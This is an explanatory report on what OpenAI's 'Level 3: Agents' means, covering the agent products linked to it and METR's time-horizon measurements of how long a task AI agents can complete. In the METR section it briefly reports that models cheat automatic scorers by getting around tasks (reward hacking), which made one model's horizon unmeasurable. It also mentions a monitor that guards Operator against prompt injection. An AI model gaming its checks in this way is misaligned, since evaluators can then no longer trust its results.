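# OpenAI's Level 3, "Agents": AI systems that act for a user over several days

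## What did OpenAI mean by Level 3?

Level 3, "Agents", is the middle step of a five-level scale that OpenAI drew up in 2024 to track its progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An agent, in this sense, is an AI system that works towards a goal set by a person through a series of actions with software tools, such as opening web pages, running code, sending messages and paying for things. A chatbot, by contrast, gives an answer and leaves the person to act on it.

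Level 3 is usually described as a system that can act for its user for several days. OpenAI never published a test for that. The only public evidence of what the company meant is a few lines in the press and some remarks by its chief executive, Sam Altman.

### The scale and its two wordings

OpenAI's leaders presented the scale to staff at an all-hands meeting on Tuesday 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later, according to the news site PYMNTS. Executives and other senior leaders had put the levels together, according to Bloomberg's article, which TechCentral reprinted. They regarded the scale as a work in progress that they might change after hearing from employees, investors and the board. At the meeting they placed OpenAI at Level 1, close to Level 2.

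Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with a one-line definition of each level. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists all five, which amount to this:

- Level 1, Chatbots: AI that converses in ordinary language
- Level 2, Reasoners: AI that solves problems about as well as people do
- Level 3, Agents: "systems that can take actions"
- Level 4, Innovators: AI that helps with invention
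- Level 5, Organizations: AI that does the work of a whole organization

The line for Level 3 gives no duration. The figure of several days comes from Bloomberg's article, where Level 3 covers systems that can "spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf". The reporters, Rachel Metz and Shirin Ghaffary, attributed this description to OpenAI's levels in general and did not put it in quotation marks, so it may be their paraphrase of something fuller that OpenAI showed or told them.

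Under the document's line, a program that can send an email on request arguably qualifies as Level 3. Bloomberg's sentence is much stricter, but it is ambiguous because "several days" can mean either elapsed time or an amount of work. A builder with two helpers, for example, can do three days' work in one day. The phrase "on a user's behalf" means that someone has delegated the task. Axios noted that the scale includes nothing about AI acting on its own initiative, without human direction.

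### What Altman said about it

Altman began using the levels in public that autumn when discussing o1, a model that plans its approach to a problem before it answers. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September. At a T-Mobile event on 18 September, Altman said that o1 had brought the company to the beginning of Level 2. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* reported him saying that the most exciting thing about Level 2 was that it "enables level three relatively quickly".

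Altman went further on 1 October at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference. According to the transcript in Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024), he said OpenAI had "clearly got to level two" with o1. The next step was to make the model "very agent like, which is our level three", which he thought the company would do in the not-too-distant future. He expected the result to feel surprisingly capable, but said most people in the room probably still wouldn't call it AGI, though some might.

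Later in the same session, he said he had in mind a system that would take a problem from a person, interact with its surroundings or with other people over several rounds, and do work that would take a very capable human multiple days. He also imagined someone asking for a month's work and getting it back in an hour, then running ten such jobs at once, then a thousand.

These remarks measure work in human time, the time a skilled person would need for the task. They fit badly with a definition based on run time, the time the agent itself works. An agent that finishes a month of human work in an hour has not run for several days. Others at OpenAI have also measured work in human time. *Making AI Agents Actually Work for You* (Beutler, 2025) describes an OpenAI research agent that does hours or even days of a junior analyst's work in 10 to 30 minutes. Joe Beutler, who leads a team of OpenAI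 engineers working with the company's largest customers, was defining "agent" rather than Level 3, but he said OpenAI uses his definition internally to decide whether to call a product an agent.

DevDay also gave good reason to doubt that Level 3 ever meant only taking actions. On stage, an OpenAI employee asked a voice assistant to get 400 chocolate-covered strawberries delivered to the venue for under $1,500. The assistant phoned the seller, played by a colleague, who quoted a price of about $1,416. It gave the address and arranged to pay in cash. By any ordinary standard, the assistant was acting on a user's behalf, yet Altman spoke that same day of Level 3 as something still to come. A year later, Beutler similarly said that a model that picks a tool from a fixed set to return a customer's purchase is useful but is not an agent.

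In 20VC's *Sam Altman on The Trajectory of Model Capability Improvements* (2024), an interview from early November, Altman's working definition of an agent was something that can take on a long task with very little oversight. He was not much interested in an agent that books one restaurant. He preferred one that calls 300 restaurants, or one that works like a clever senior colleague on a project lasting several days. He still seems to have expected some oversight, because his account of Level 3 in Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024), another interview from that month, includes agents "asking people for help when they need it". TIME's definition in January 2025 was stricter: agents work without human intervention and may take actions for days at a time.

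Agents also have to be reliable. At DevDay, Altman said that safety and alignment, meaning getting a system to do what its user intends, stood in the way of agents that control a computer. He thought the capability was nearly there and that trust would be "the long haul". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said that a 99% accurate model allows quite different products from a 90% accurate one. Errors compound when an agent works through many steps. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and the agent can't fix its mistakes, it finishes about 35% of such tasks at 90% accuracy per step and about 90% of them at 99%. With a hundred steps, even 99% accuracy per step lets it finish only about 37%. Real agents can notice and fix some of their errors, so these figures understate how often they would succeed, but they help explain why an agent that performs impressively in a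 demonstration may be far from one people would trust to spend their money unsupervised.

### Four readings

Taken together, these texts support at least four readings of Level 3:

- (a) The system takes actions at all. This is the document's one-line definition taken literally.
- (b) It completes tasks worth days of human time. Altman's DevDay remarks fit this best.
- (c) It runs for days by the clock, which is the plainest sense of Bloomberg's "spend several days".
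- (d) It does such work for an ordinary user, reliably and with little supervision. "On a user's behalf" points this way, since a user is a customer and not an engineer in OpenAI's lab, and so does most of what Altman said about oversight and trust.

A researcher has to get to a conference in Lisbon. She picks a flight herself and tells a chatbot with a booking tool to buy it. The chatbot has taken an action, but one that would have taken her only five minutes. A better system might read the program, compare a few hundred combinations of flights and hotels, register her, book everything and fill in the forms for a travel grant and a visa, all within forty minutes. If a human assistant would have needed three days for this, the system has done several days of work measured by human time, but not by its own run time. The opposite is true of a script that checks one fare every hour for a week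 and buys the ticket when the price drops, because a person could do that work in minutes. A third system could handle the whole trip over five days, wait for the visa office to reply and rebook when the hotel cancels, but need her approval on every page or get the dates wrong on one trip in four. That is days of work by either measure, but she still could not leave the system to do it alone.

Some readings of Level 3 are more plausible than others. Including any system that takes actions sets too weak a requirement, given Altman's remarks. It would also let in Operator, the web-browsing agent OpenAI released in January 2025, however short its tasks. If the system must itself run for days, making an agent faster could take it out of Level 3. Running for days is still a meaningful requirement, because some tasks take that long when other people are slow to answer, and an agent has to keep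 track of its purpose in the meantime. Measuring a task by how long it would take a person avoids the problem with speed. "Time horizons", the standard measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, use this unit. But it doesn't account for how much help the system had along the way. Altman's remarks seem closest to a combination in which the system does tasks that would take a person days, with little supervision, though he never defined Level 3 in those terms.

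### Do the levels come in order?

The name "Level 3" implies that agents come after Level 2 and before Level 4. David Manheim (2024) disputed this within days of Bloomberg's article, in *Misnaming and Other Issues with OpenAI's "Human Level" Superintelligence Hierarchy*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. He argued that the five descriptions are distinct applications or outcomes and do not form a hierarchy. To treat them as levels, OpenAI would need to know what each stage requires and have reason to think the stages arrive in sequence, and he doubted both. Bloomberg had described Level 2 as solving basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools. Manheim pointed out that plenty of people who act competently for others could not do that, and that organizations without a single PhD run grocery stores and taxi companies. He also saw no way to tell whether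 AI that innovates would come before or after AI that works independently for days. He suspected that the levels were mostly marketing, but allowed that the full version of the scale might answer his objections.

OpenAI's levels name different things a system might do, and their order is a prediction that could turn out wrong. Altman more or less acknowledged this to Y Combinator when he called the levels "our best guess roughly of the order of things". Google DeepMind's researchers had published a different kind of five-level scale in 2023, which grades performance. Goldman's Fortune article *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (2024) lists its levels as emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. Their order is true by definition, because an expert must be at least competent.

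OpenAI gave a reason for the guess, at least for the step from reasoning to acting. At DevDay, according to Latent Space's transcript, Weil said that o1 and its successors would make agents possible because such models can "take hard problems, break them into simpler problems, and act on them". On the Lisbon trip, for example, the flight depends on the dates, the dates depend on which sessions matter, and none of it is worth paying for if the visa will not arrive in time. A system that cannot work out these dependencies will still act, but in the wrong order. Altman similarly predicted that the best reasoning models would make the best agents.

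This is a decent answer, but only for hard tasks. It explains why better reasoning makes for better agents, but not why an agent needs the reasoning of someone with a doctorate, which most errands don't require. Reasoning is also not enough by itself. At the time of DevDay, o1 could not yet call functions, which is how a model triggers other software, though Weil promised the feature by the end of the year. The company's best reasoning model therefore could not place an order, while a voice assistant built on a different model could. To that extent, Manheim seems right that reasoning and acting are separate abilities. Weil's argument supports the view that Level 3, in any demanding sense, needs both.

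This part of the guess has held up fairly well. According to *2026*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, reasoning arrived with o1 in late 2024, and agents that can keep working on a long task came only later, when Claude Code and other coding agents crossed a threshold. That is one investor's chronology, and even if it is right, it doesn't show that reasoning had to come before agents.

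Altman told Y Combinator that he had changed his mind about how hard Level 4 would be. He used to expect a quick move from Level 2 to Level 3, then a much harder one to Level 4 that would need some sizable new ideas. He now thought people could get a great deal of innovation out of existing models by using them creatively, partly because of a demonstration he saw at a hackathon for o1. A start-up's software had repeatedly improved the design of an airfoil, from one that would not fly to one with competitive lift. If he was right, some of Level 4 was appearing before OpenAI had claimed Level 3, which is the kind of disorder Manheim had predicted.

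### Where AGI falls on the scale

The scale was supposed to measure progress towards AGI, but the term does not appear in any of the five levels. Goldman asked whether OpenAI would declare AGI at Level 5, at Level 4 when an AI helps to invent a cure for cancer, or at some future Level 6. She thought the vagueness might suit the company. The word alarms people, and declaring AGI would also have had commercial consequences. Under OpenAI's structure at the time, the board decided when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's license did not cover such a system.

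In a Bloomberg interview published on 5 January 2025 and excerpted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, Altman said that AGI had become "a very sloppy term" and that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", meaning each of the five levels. The hope was that the levels would give a more specific sense of AI's progress than asking whether a system is AGI.

On this view, the scale does not need a line marked AGI, and reaching Level 3 would not settle whether OpenAI had met its own definition of AGI. An agent might plan trips and fix software for days and still do worse than people at most economically valuable work. The levels may not be more specific than the term "AGI", however. Axios had worried from the start that OpenAI might only be replacing one vague term with others, since "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI. Level 3 is a little more specific than its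 neighbors because "several days" is a quantity, but OpenAI never specified what it measured.

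## Which products were presented as Level 3?

OpenAI rarely called its products Level 3, though the ones it did label might show what it meant by the term. The clearest case is Operator, which Altman linked to Level 3 in one spoken sentence at its launch in January 2025. Journalists and bloggers applied much of the other Level 3 labeling.

Altman had already raised expectations that month in his blog post "Reflections", which NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* dates to 6 January. He wrote that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* pairs this with his statement in the same post that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI.

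This sets a different test from Level 3, which is about whether an agent can act for a user over several days. An agent that sorts invoices in two minutes each could change a company's output without working on any task for long. An agent could also spend a week arranging one family's move and make no difference to any company.

### Altman's sentence and the coverage

OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025 for American subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. According to GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Altman closed the livestream by calling the launch "the beginning of our step into Agents Level 3 on our tiers".

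The phrase is cautious, and he had spoken of Level 2 in much the same way two weeks before he said OpenAI had clearly reached it. OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing Operator* (2025), is even more cautious. It calls the product a research preview and "one of our first agents", and it doesn't mention the levels.

Some coverage dropped the caution. AI Agents Directory's *OpenAI Operator Launch* (2025) called Operator the "First Level 3 AI" on OpenAI's roadmap. AiFun's *OpenAI L3-level AI intelligence when the first shot!* linked Operator to the workforce forecast, and TokenRing's *OpenAI's Operator Takes the Reins* (2026) described the launch as "the arrival of Level 3". Kowalski's *OpenAI Unveils 'Operator'* changed Altman's quotation to "This is our beginning to enter Level 3", under a heading that said OpenAI had already entered it. But Kowalski wrote that he would remain skeptical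 of the label until he saw how such agents handled complex work with many steps.

These are minor outlets, and their calling Operator Level 3 is not evidence of what it could do. They matter mainly because a reader could easily think the claim came from OpenAI.

### How Operator worked

Operator ran on a model called Computer-Using Agent, which combined the image-reading ability of an existing model, GPT-4o, with further training in reasoning. Until then, a developer who wanted a model to order groceries usually needed the shop to offer an API, a channel through which one program sends commands to another. Most websites don't have one. Operator used the ordinary web page instead, as a person would, through a loop that OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) sets out:

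1. The model receives a screenshot of the browser.
2. It reasons in words about what the current and earlier screenshots show, and picks the next action.
3. It clicks, scrolls or types, using a virtual mouse and keyboard.
4. A new screenshot shows what the action did, and the loop starts again. It ends when the model judges that the task is done or that it needs the user.

At the launch, OpenAI's Yash Kumar asked Operator to use the booking site OpenTable to reserve a table for two at Beretta, a restaurant in San Francisco, for 7 p.m. that evening. Operator opened a browser on a remote machine and searched OpenTable for the restaurant. OpenTable had set the location to Virginia, but Kumar had saved an instruction that he lived in San Francisco, and Operator corrected the city without help. There was no table at 7, so it stopped and offered 7:45, which Kumar accepted. It then asked him to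 confirm before booking, and he did. He estimated that this had taken about 50 seconds. By then the 7:45 table was gone, so he told Operator to try 8:15 and moved on to groceries while it did.

Kumar made three interventions in that short time, an intervention being any correction, answer or approval that a person gives an agent during a task. Two of them were reasonable, since only the diner knows whether 7:45 or 8:15 will do, and a human assistant would probably have asked too. The other was a confirmation, which Operator asked for even though Kumar had just agreed to 7:45. OpenAI had trained it to ask for confirmation before any step with outside effects, such as submitting an order or sending an email. One of Kumar's colleagues said on the livestream that confirmations were the main protection against the agent's own mistakes, such as booking the wrong hotel room.

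Operator also handed the browser back to the user for passwords, payment details and CAPTCHAs. The user had to watch it work on email and financial sites, and it declined banking transactions. A second model monitored for prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, and could pause the task if it detected anything suspicious.

If Level 3 requires an agent to work with little supervision, OpenAI deliberately kept Operator below it. The launch scores suggest that the model often couldn't have worked alone even if OpenAI had let it.

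### The launch scores

The OSWorld benchmark tests whether an agent can operate a whole computer running a system such as Ubuntu, Windows or macOS. In one task, the agent has to download the remaining lecture slides for a programming course into an open folder without changing the file names. According to OpenAI, Operator's model completed 38.1% of the tasks. The previous best system had completed 22.0%, and people complete 72.4%. WebArena tests browsing on imitation websites, including online shops, forums and store-management software. The model scored 58.1% on it, compared with 78.2% for people.

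OpenAI also published results for a few tasks it had run ten times each. The model built a shopping list in the to-do app Todoist every time, but it found a suitable townhouse on the property site Redfin only three times. It also had to find a London concert hall for 150 people. It succeeded eight times when the prompt gave exact hours and told it to check the site's filters, but only three times without those hints, so the better result depended on the user knowing how to search the site.

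Agents have since become much better at this kind of work. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on OSWorld, slightly above the human score, according to Greyling's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 Computer Use Agent*. By mid-2026, gentic.news listed scores of 78.7% for an OpenAI model from May and 82.8% for an Anthropic model. Those two scores are from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, so they aren't strictly comparable with Operator's. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6.1 Sol in September. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe it as better at computer use than the model before it.

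Based on these numbers, an agent in late 2026 can probably handle a short task on a screen about as reliably as a person. But OSWorld's tasks are short, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether an agent can work on a project for days.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined Operator with deep research, an earlier OpenAI agent that reads many web pages and writes a report. Operator could click and type but was poor at long analysis, while deep research could analyze but couldn't log in to a site or fill out a form. People had also been giving Operator many jobs that suited deep research better, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025).

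The combined agent had its own virtual computer, with a visual browser, a faster text-only browser and a terminal for running code. It could also read from connected services such as Gmail. OpenAI suggested asking it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, or to analyze three competitors and turn the results into slides.

These are larger jobs than booking a table, and some would take a person hours. In an internal test, expert judges compared the agent's output on professional tasks, such as a competitive analysis of urgent-care clinics, with work by strong human professionals. OpenAI reported that the agent's output was as good or better in roughly half the cases. This was an advance in how much human work an agent could do, but half is a low rate for someone who wants to hand over a task without checking the result.

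ChatGPT Agent's run times were still short. In a test for Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Agent handles my most annoying tasks*, it took six minutes to find a particular toy and put it in a shopping cart. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, an interview with three of the people who built the agent, describes tasks lasting up to an hour.

Operator's users had often complained that it was slow and kept asking for help with things it should have managed alone, and Futurism's *Double Agent* reported little sign that the new agent had fixed this. Isa Fulford, the project's research lead, admitted that the new agent had taken almost an hour to order cupcakes, but said this was still easier than ordering them herself.

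Fulford has a point, since an hour's wait matters little to a user who is busy with something else. But ChatGPT agent still asked permission before a purchase and needed the user to watch while it sent an email. If it asks for approval forty minutes into a cupcake order, and the user is in a meeting, the order is delayed until she responds. Lee (2025), in *ChatGPT Agent*, judged the agent a big improvement on its predecessors but not reliable enough for important tasks.

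Altman said that watching ChatGPT agent use a computer was a "feel the agi" moment for him, but that remark doesn't place the product on the scale. OpenAI called the product an agent, but its launch post doesn't mention Level 3. In a talk on IT Revolution's video site, an OpenAI speaker named deep research, ChatGPT agent and Codex, the company's coding agent, as products it had released under the internal definition that Beutler described. That definition doesn't require a product to run for even an hour.

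### The products that replaced them

OpenAI no longer offers Operator or ChatGPT agent. It merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and now marks the launch post for ChatGPT agent as outdated. On its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI states that the product "is no longer available" and directs users to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI also retired Atlas, a web browser with its own agent mode, and scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*.

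ChatGPT Work came out on 9 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, called it "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful" and found that the name covers two products. One runs in the cloud and keeps its files from one session to the next. It can use a browser, run code, start helper agents and run tasks on a schedule. The other runs on the user's own computer and can work with the files and programs there.

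OpenAI claims in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) that ChatGPT Work can "stay with a project for hours if needed". That is much longer than Operator's 50 seconds. It is also longer than tasks lasted in the Atlas browser's agent mode, where they tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). But it is still short of the several days that define Level 3.

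OpenAI's examples involve longer tasks when measured by the time people would need to do them. Its finance team reportedly cut the month-end close and forecasting from days to hours. Its sales team turned a first conversation with a customer into a tailored demonstration within 24 hours, a job that would normally take weeks. But OpenAI is describing its own product, and in the sales case ChatGPT Work passed the request to a human specialist and worked with the technical team, so it is hard to tell how much of the time saved was due to the agent.

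Users can now choose how closely to supervise ChatGPT Work, which has three permission settings. Zapier warned that the two looser ones greatly increase the chance of something going wrong. ChatGPT agent let users take over the browser when a site required a login, but ChatGPT Work did not, at least at first. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer complained that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but couldn't get past the login.

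### Does OpenAI say that any of them can work for days?

Codex began as a tool for programmers, though OpenAI said that more than a million people were using it for other work by July 2026. In November 2025, OpenAI said that a new Codex model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, could work for 24 hours without a break (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI says its new coding model can work for 24 hours straight*). In April 2026, it said that Codex could schedule its own future tasks and wake up to continue a long project "potentially across days or weeks" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI turns Codex into an always-on coding agent that watches your screen*).

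This is OpenAI's closest product description to Bloomberg's wording for Level 3, but Codex doesn't work continuously. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work*, a guide for users, explains that recurring wake-up calls bring Codex back to the same conversation, with everything it has learned so far. Codex checks whether anything has changed, does what it can and stops until the next call. This can repeat until some condition is met.

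People also work this way when they send an email and return to the task once they get a reply. But a two-week Codex task may do little more than the script that checks a fare every hour, or it may rebuild a large program, and OpenAI's phrase covers both. In the guide, the user also stays involved, reviewing the next decision on a phone and approving or redirecting the work.

User requests give some idea of typical use. SmarterX, summarizing a study by OpenAI, reported that 26% of individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person eight hours or more, or at least one working day. The figure counts requests, whether or not Codex completed them. The longest successful coding runs that a user at Zapier mentioned took a little over six hours.

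The only one of these products that Altman tied to Level 3 at its launch was also the one with the shortest tasks:

| Product | Date | What it could act on | Typical run time | When it needed the user | Who called it Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | Websites | Minutes | Logins, payments, orders, emails, or when stuck | Altman ("the beginning of our step"), then several outlets |
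| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Websites, code, files, connected apps | Minutes to about an hour | Logins, purchases, emails | Not OpenAI's launch post |
| Codex, with self-scheduling | April 2026 | Code, files, developer tools | Hours; days or weeks with pauses, according to OpenAI | Reviews and approvals, depending on settings | No known claim by OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Work | 9 July 2026 | Websites, code, files, connected apps, the user's computer | Up to hours, according to OpenAI | Important actions, depending on settings | Not OpenAI's launch post |

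## How long a task can AI agents complete?

The standard measure of a task's length is how long it would take a person. The run times in OpenAI's product claims are a poor guide to how much work an agent can do, because agents usually work much faster than people. The best agents of late 2026 complete about half of software tasks that would take a skilled person a working week. They do much worse on the everyday work of OpenAI's own researchers, finishing slightly under half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

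### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A system's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take on the tasks that the system completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR estimated it with the set of tasks it was using in early 2026:

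1. METR wrote 228 software tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. Each came with instructions and a program that scored the result as a success or a failure.
2. Software engineers attempted the tasks against the clock, typically about four times per task. METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurement and took an expert's figure instead.
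3. Each AI system attempted the same tasks by itself, usually several times. How long the system took did not count.
4. METR fitted a curve for each system that relates its chance of success to human time.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the system's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

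A hypothetical system might have h = 40 hours and b = 0.6. At its 80% horizon, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, and halving 40 hours 2.31 times leaves about 8 hours. The system's horizon therefore falls from a week's work at 50% success to a day's work at 80%. If the curve still held at 99%, the horizon there would be about 12 minutes.

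A system with a 50% horizon usually passes some tasks consistently and fails others consistently, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a system attempted the same task repeatedly, it either passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, as the simple version of the curve assumes. The invented system would probably be dependable on some week-long tasks and almost always fail at others. Asking it to try again would therefore help its user less than she might expect, and she would benefit a good deal from knowing which kind of task she had.

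### METR's results in 2026

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. By January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That month, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 then came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra decided that her forecast had been much too conservative.

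She didn't take the 12 hours literally, though. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test such a system. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview made the problem worse that spring. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. When a system already passes nearly all the short tasks, another pass reveals almost nothing more, so the estimate depended heavily on a handful of long tasks.

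In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR noted that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took contractors 8 hours or less, and that it would have to build much longer ones. These are expensive to make because someone has to spend days doing each task, preferably more than once, to find out how long it takes.

Cheating also makes the time horizon harder to measure. An automatic scorer can pass a system that has found a way around the task, and the horizon then depends on whether METR counts those runs as successes or failures. In June, METR said it could not produce a robust horizon figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert discusses under the heading of models that cheat.

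METR published a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Citing an earlier news report, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the leading models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

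At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. By Cotra's account, they doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which is less than a fourfold annual increase. Three doublings would raise January's five hours to forty, so the new figure is roughly what a doubling time of three or four months would produce, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

The same models did badly where the work needed judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, but its staff considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

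The likely reason is how companies train them. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outcomes, so it works best when a program can check the outcome quickly, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said the weak results did not surprise him.

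Many jobs that people would like to delegate contain both kinds of work. An agent planning the Lisbon trip can easily check whether it has booked a hotel for the right nights, but it would have more trouble checking whether the researcher picked the right conference. She may not know that herself until a year later.

### How far to trust the figure

Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, mainly to test the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. They found that this mostly holds, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder. A system whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold.

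This matters more for the history of the trend than for today's strongest systems, for which the improved curves nearly coincide with the simple one. The paper does not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Its warning about longer tasks is more serious. The old tasks went up to about 30 hours, and there is no reason in advance to expect the same relationship beyond that. In the multi-day range that Level 3 concerns, week-long tasks might be hardly any harder than three-day tasks, or very much harder.

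The human times are uncertain too. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without treating them as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable:

- Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A task that defeats some engineers is harder than the times of the successful ones suggest.
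- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

For a 40-hour horizon, that factor gives a range of about 17 to 92 hours, or two working days to more than two working weeks. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the doubling time could also be wrong, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

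This work provides little evidence about jobs outside software. Nguyen and Fithian point to two earlier studies, one on understanding video and another on a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which the time a task takes people was a poor predictor of whether AI could do it. Where that is the case, a system may fail at some five-minute jobs and complete others that take people days, so it makes little sense to say that it has a horizon of a week.

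### OpenAI's data on its own researchers

OpenAI has a goal that sounds a lot like Level 3. The Information reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted in autumn 2025 that it would have AI able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It described a research intern as a system that people direct and that can handle clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

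The definition measures tasks by how long a person would need, and it leaves a person in charge. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort its researchers' requests by the time a person would probably need, and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range.

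If half of six-hour tasks are completed without an intervention, and interventions come at a steady rate, then roughly one 40-hour task in a hundred would be completed without one. The rate may well not be steady, since a person who has explained the job properly at the start may have less to explain later. Some interventions also aren't signs of failure, such as when a researcher sees an early result and changes her mind. Still, a system that needs a person at least once in most half-day tasks is unlikely to get through a week alone very often.

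OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. This figure is the total run time of all agents across the organization, divided into eight-hour days, though Jungco (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound like three additional researchers for each human one. It comes to about 25 agent-hours per human workday, which is more than a single agent could run in one calendar day. Twenty-five agents running for one hour each would produce the same number, as would five running for five hours each. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, and those agents can start others.

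The figure doesn't measure output either. An agent might do a day's human work in its hour, or spend the hour going in circles.

OpenAI followed this on 18 November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), whose title refers to the agents' uneven abilities. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a trained model. Even among technical tasks at one company, success evidently depends a great deal on the type of work as well as its length.

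### Are horizons in real work much shorter?

Three days later, Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading, using OpenAI's data and similar data from Google. He compared 80% horizons model for model and found that estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. When he used the frontier of AI on 1 September instead, the ratios rose to 133 and 177. The benchmark horizon in that second comparison was 26.7 hours, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

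Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favor tidy tasks. METR includes only tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most real work has neither. He acknowledges that METR knows this and is trying to fix it.

The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score; METR did not measure it. Lee shows the problem with this method in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra leads the overall index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but on software benchmarks alone it trails by 164 to 167. Converting the overall score into a time horizon for software tasks therefore gives Astra credit for its mathematics.

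Naam has received this objection and another, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied. He had little data on Anthropic because, he complains, the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

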